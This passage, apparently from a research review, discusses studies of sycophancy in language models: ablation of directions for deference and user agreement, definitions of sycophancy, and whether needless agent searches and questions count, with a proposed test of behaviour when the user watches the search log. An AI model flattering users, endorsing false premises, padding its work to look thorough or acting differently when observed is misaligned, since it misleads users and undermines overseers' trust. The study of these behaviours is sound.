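Removing each direction mainly affected the matching kind of deference. Two other model families showed the same pattern, but results for a third, OLMo-2, did not clearly separate the two. Kumar and Chopra conclude that deference to sources and agreement with users need separate tests. Their results are compatible with those of Shapira and colleagues, despite the seemingly opposed conclusions, if the two tendencies share only some of their mechanisms. In Qwen, removing either direction also weakened the other tendency. The two studies used different models and methods,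 so we can't compare how much overlap they found.

Sycophancy may have several causes. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) lists deference to authority, uncertainty and conflict avoidance among the possible reasons for agreeing with a user. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that the weights that contribute to agreement with false claims also contribute to excessive praise or validation.

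Neither study looked for the internal causes of self-consistency. Removing the weights for sycophancy reduced updating even when the model had not yet given an answer, so those weights can't work only by making the model less likely to keep an earlier answer. This result doesn't settle whether a separate mechanism makes the model more likely to keep one. Researchers could use examples from the comparison of shown and hidden answers to look for such a mechanism, then disable it and check whether the model still defers to users as much as before. No one appears to have done this, so the evidence for separate causes is behavioural.

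### Whether needless searches and questions count as sycophancy

Whether over-searching and over-asking are sycophantic depends partly on the definition of sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) identifies a popular definition, in which a model favours answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) similarly describes ways a reply shifts towards the user, such as endorsing a false claim, building on a flawed premise or giving misleading praise.

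By these definitions, repeating the fare query isn't sycophantic, because the user has expressed no view for the agent to favour. Searching for the number of eggs a tiger lays is more plausibly sycophantic, since it builds on the user's false premise. An unnecessary question about style is harder to classify, because it defers to the user's taste without sacrificing the truth.

A broader definition of sycophancy would also cover turns meant to make the user happy in the short term. This is close to an older description of sycophants by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* cites. For example, an agent might search again to look thorough, or ask a question to seem attentive. We can't identify this motive from a transcript, because the same turn could come from caution, habit or a reward that doesn't penalize extra turns.

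The evidence is indirect. In *LHAW*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked a waiting user about twice as many questions as a busy one, but a considerate assistant would do the same. The ratings in the smart-lock experiment suggest that training on user satisfaction could also encourage needless questions, but nobody tested whether it does.

There also seems to be no experiment on whether models that defer more to users make more needless searches, or whether removing the weights that support sycophancy reduces those searches. The private-grader test would be easy to adapt. Researchers could give an agent the same task and tools in every run, tell it in half the runs that the user will read its search log, and count the needless searches. This wouldn't work as well for questions, because the user has to see a question for the agent to ask it.
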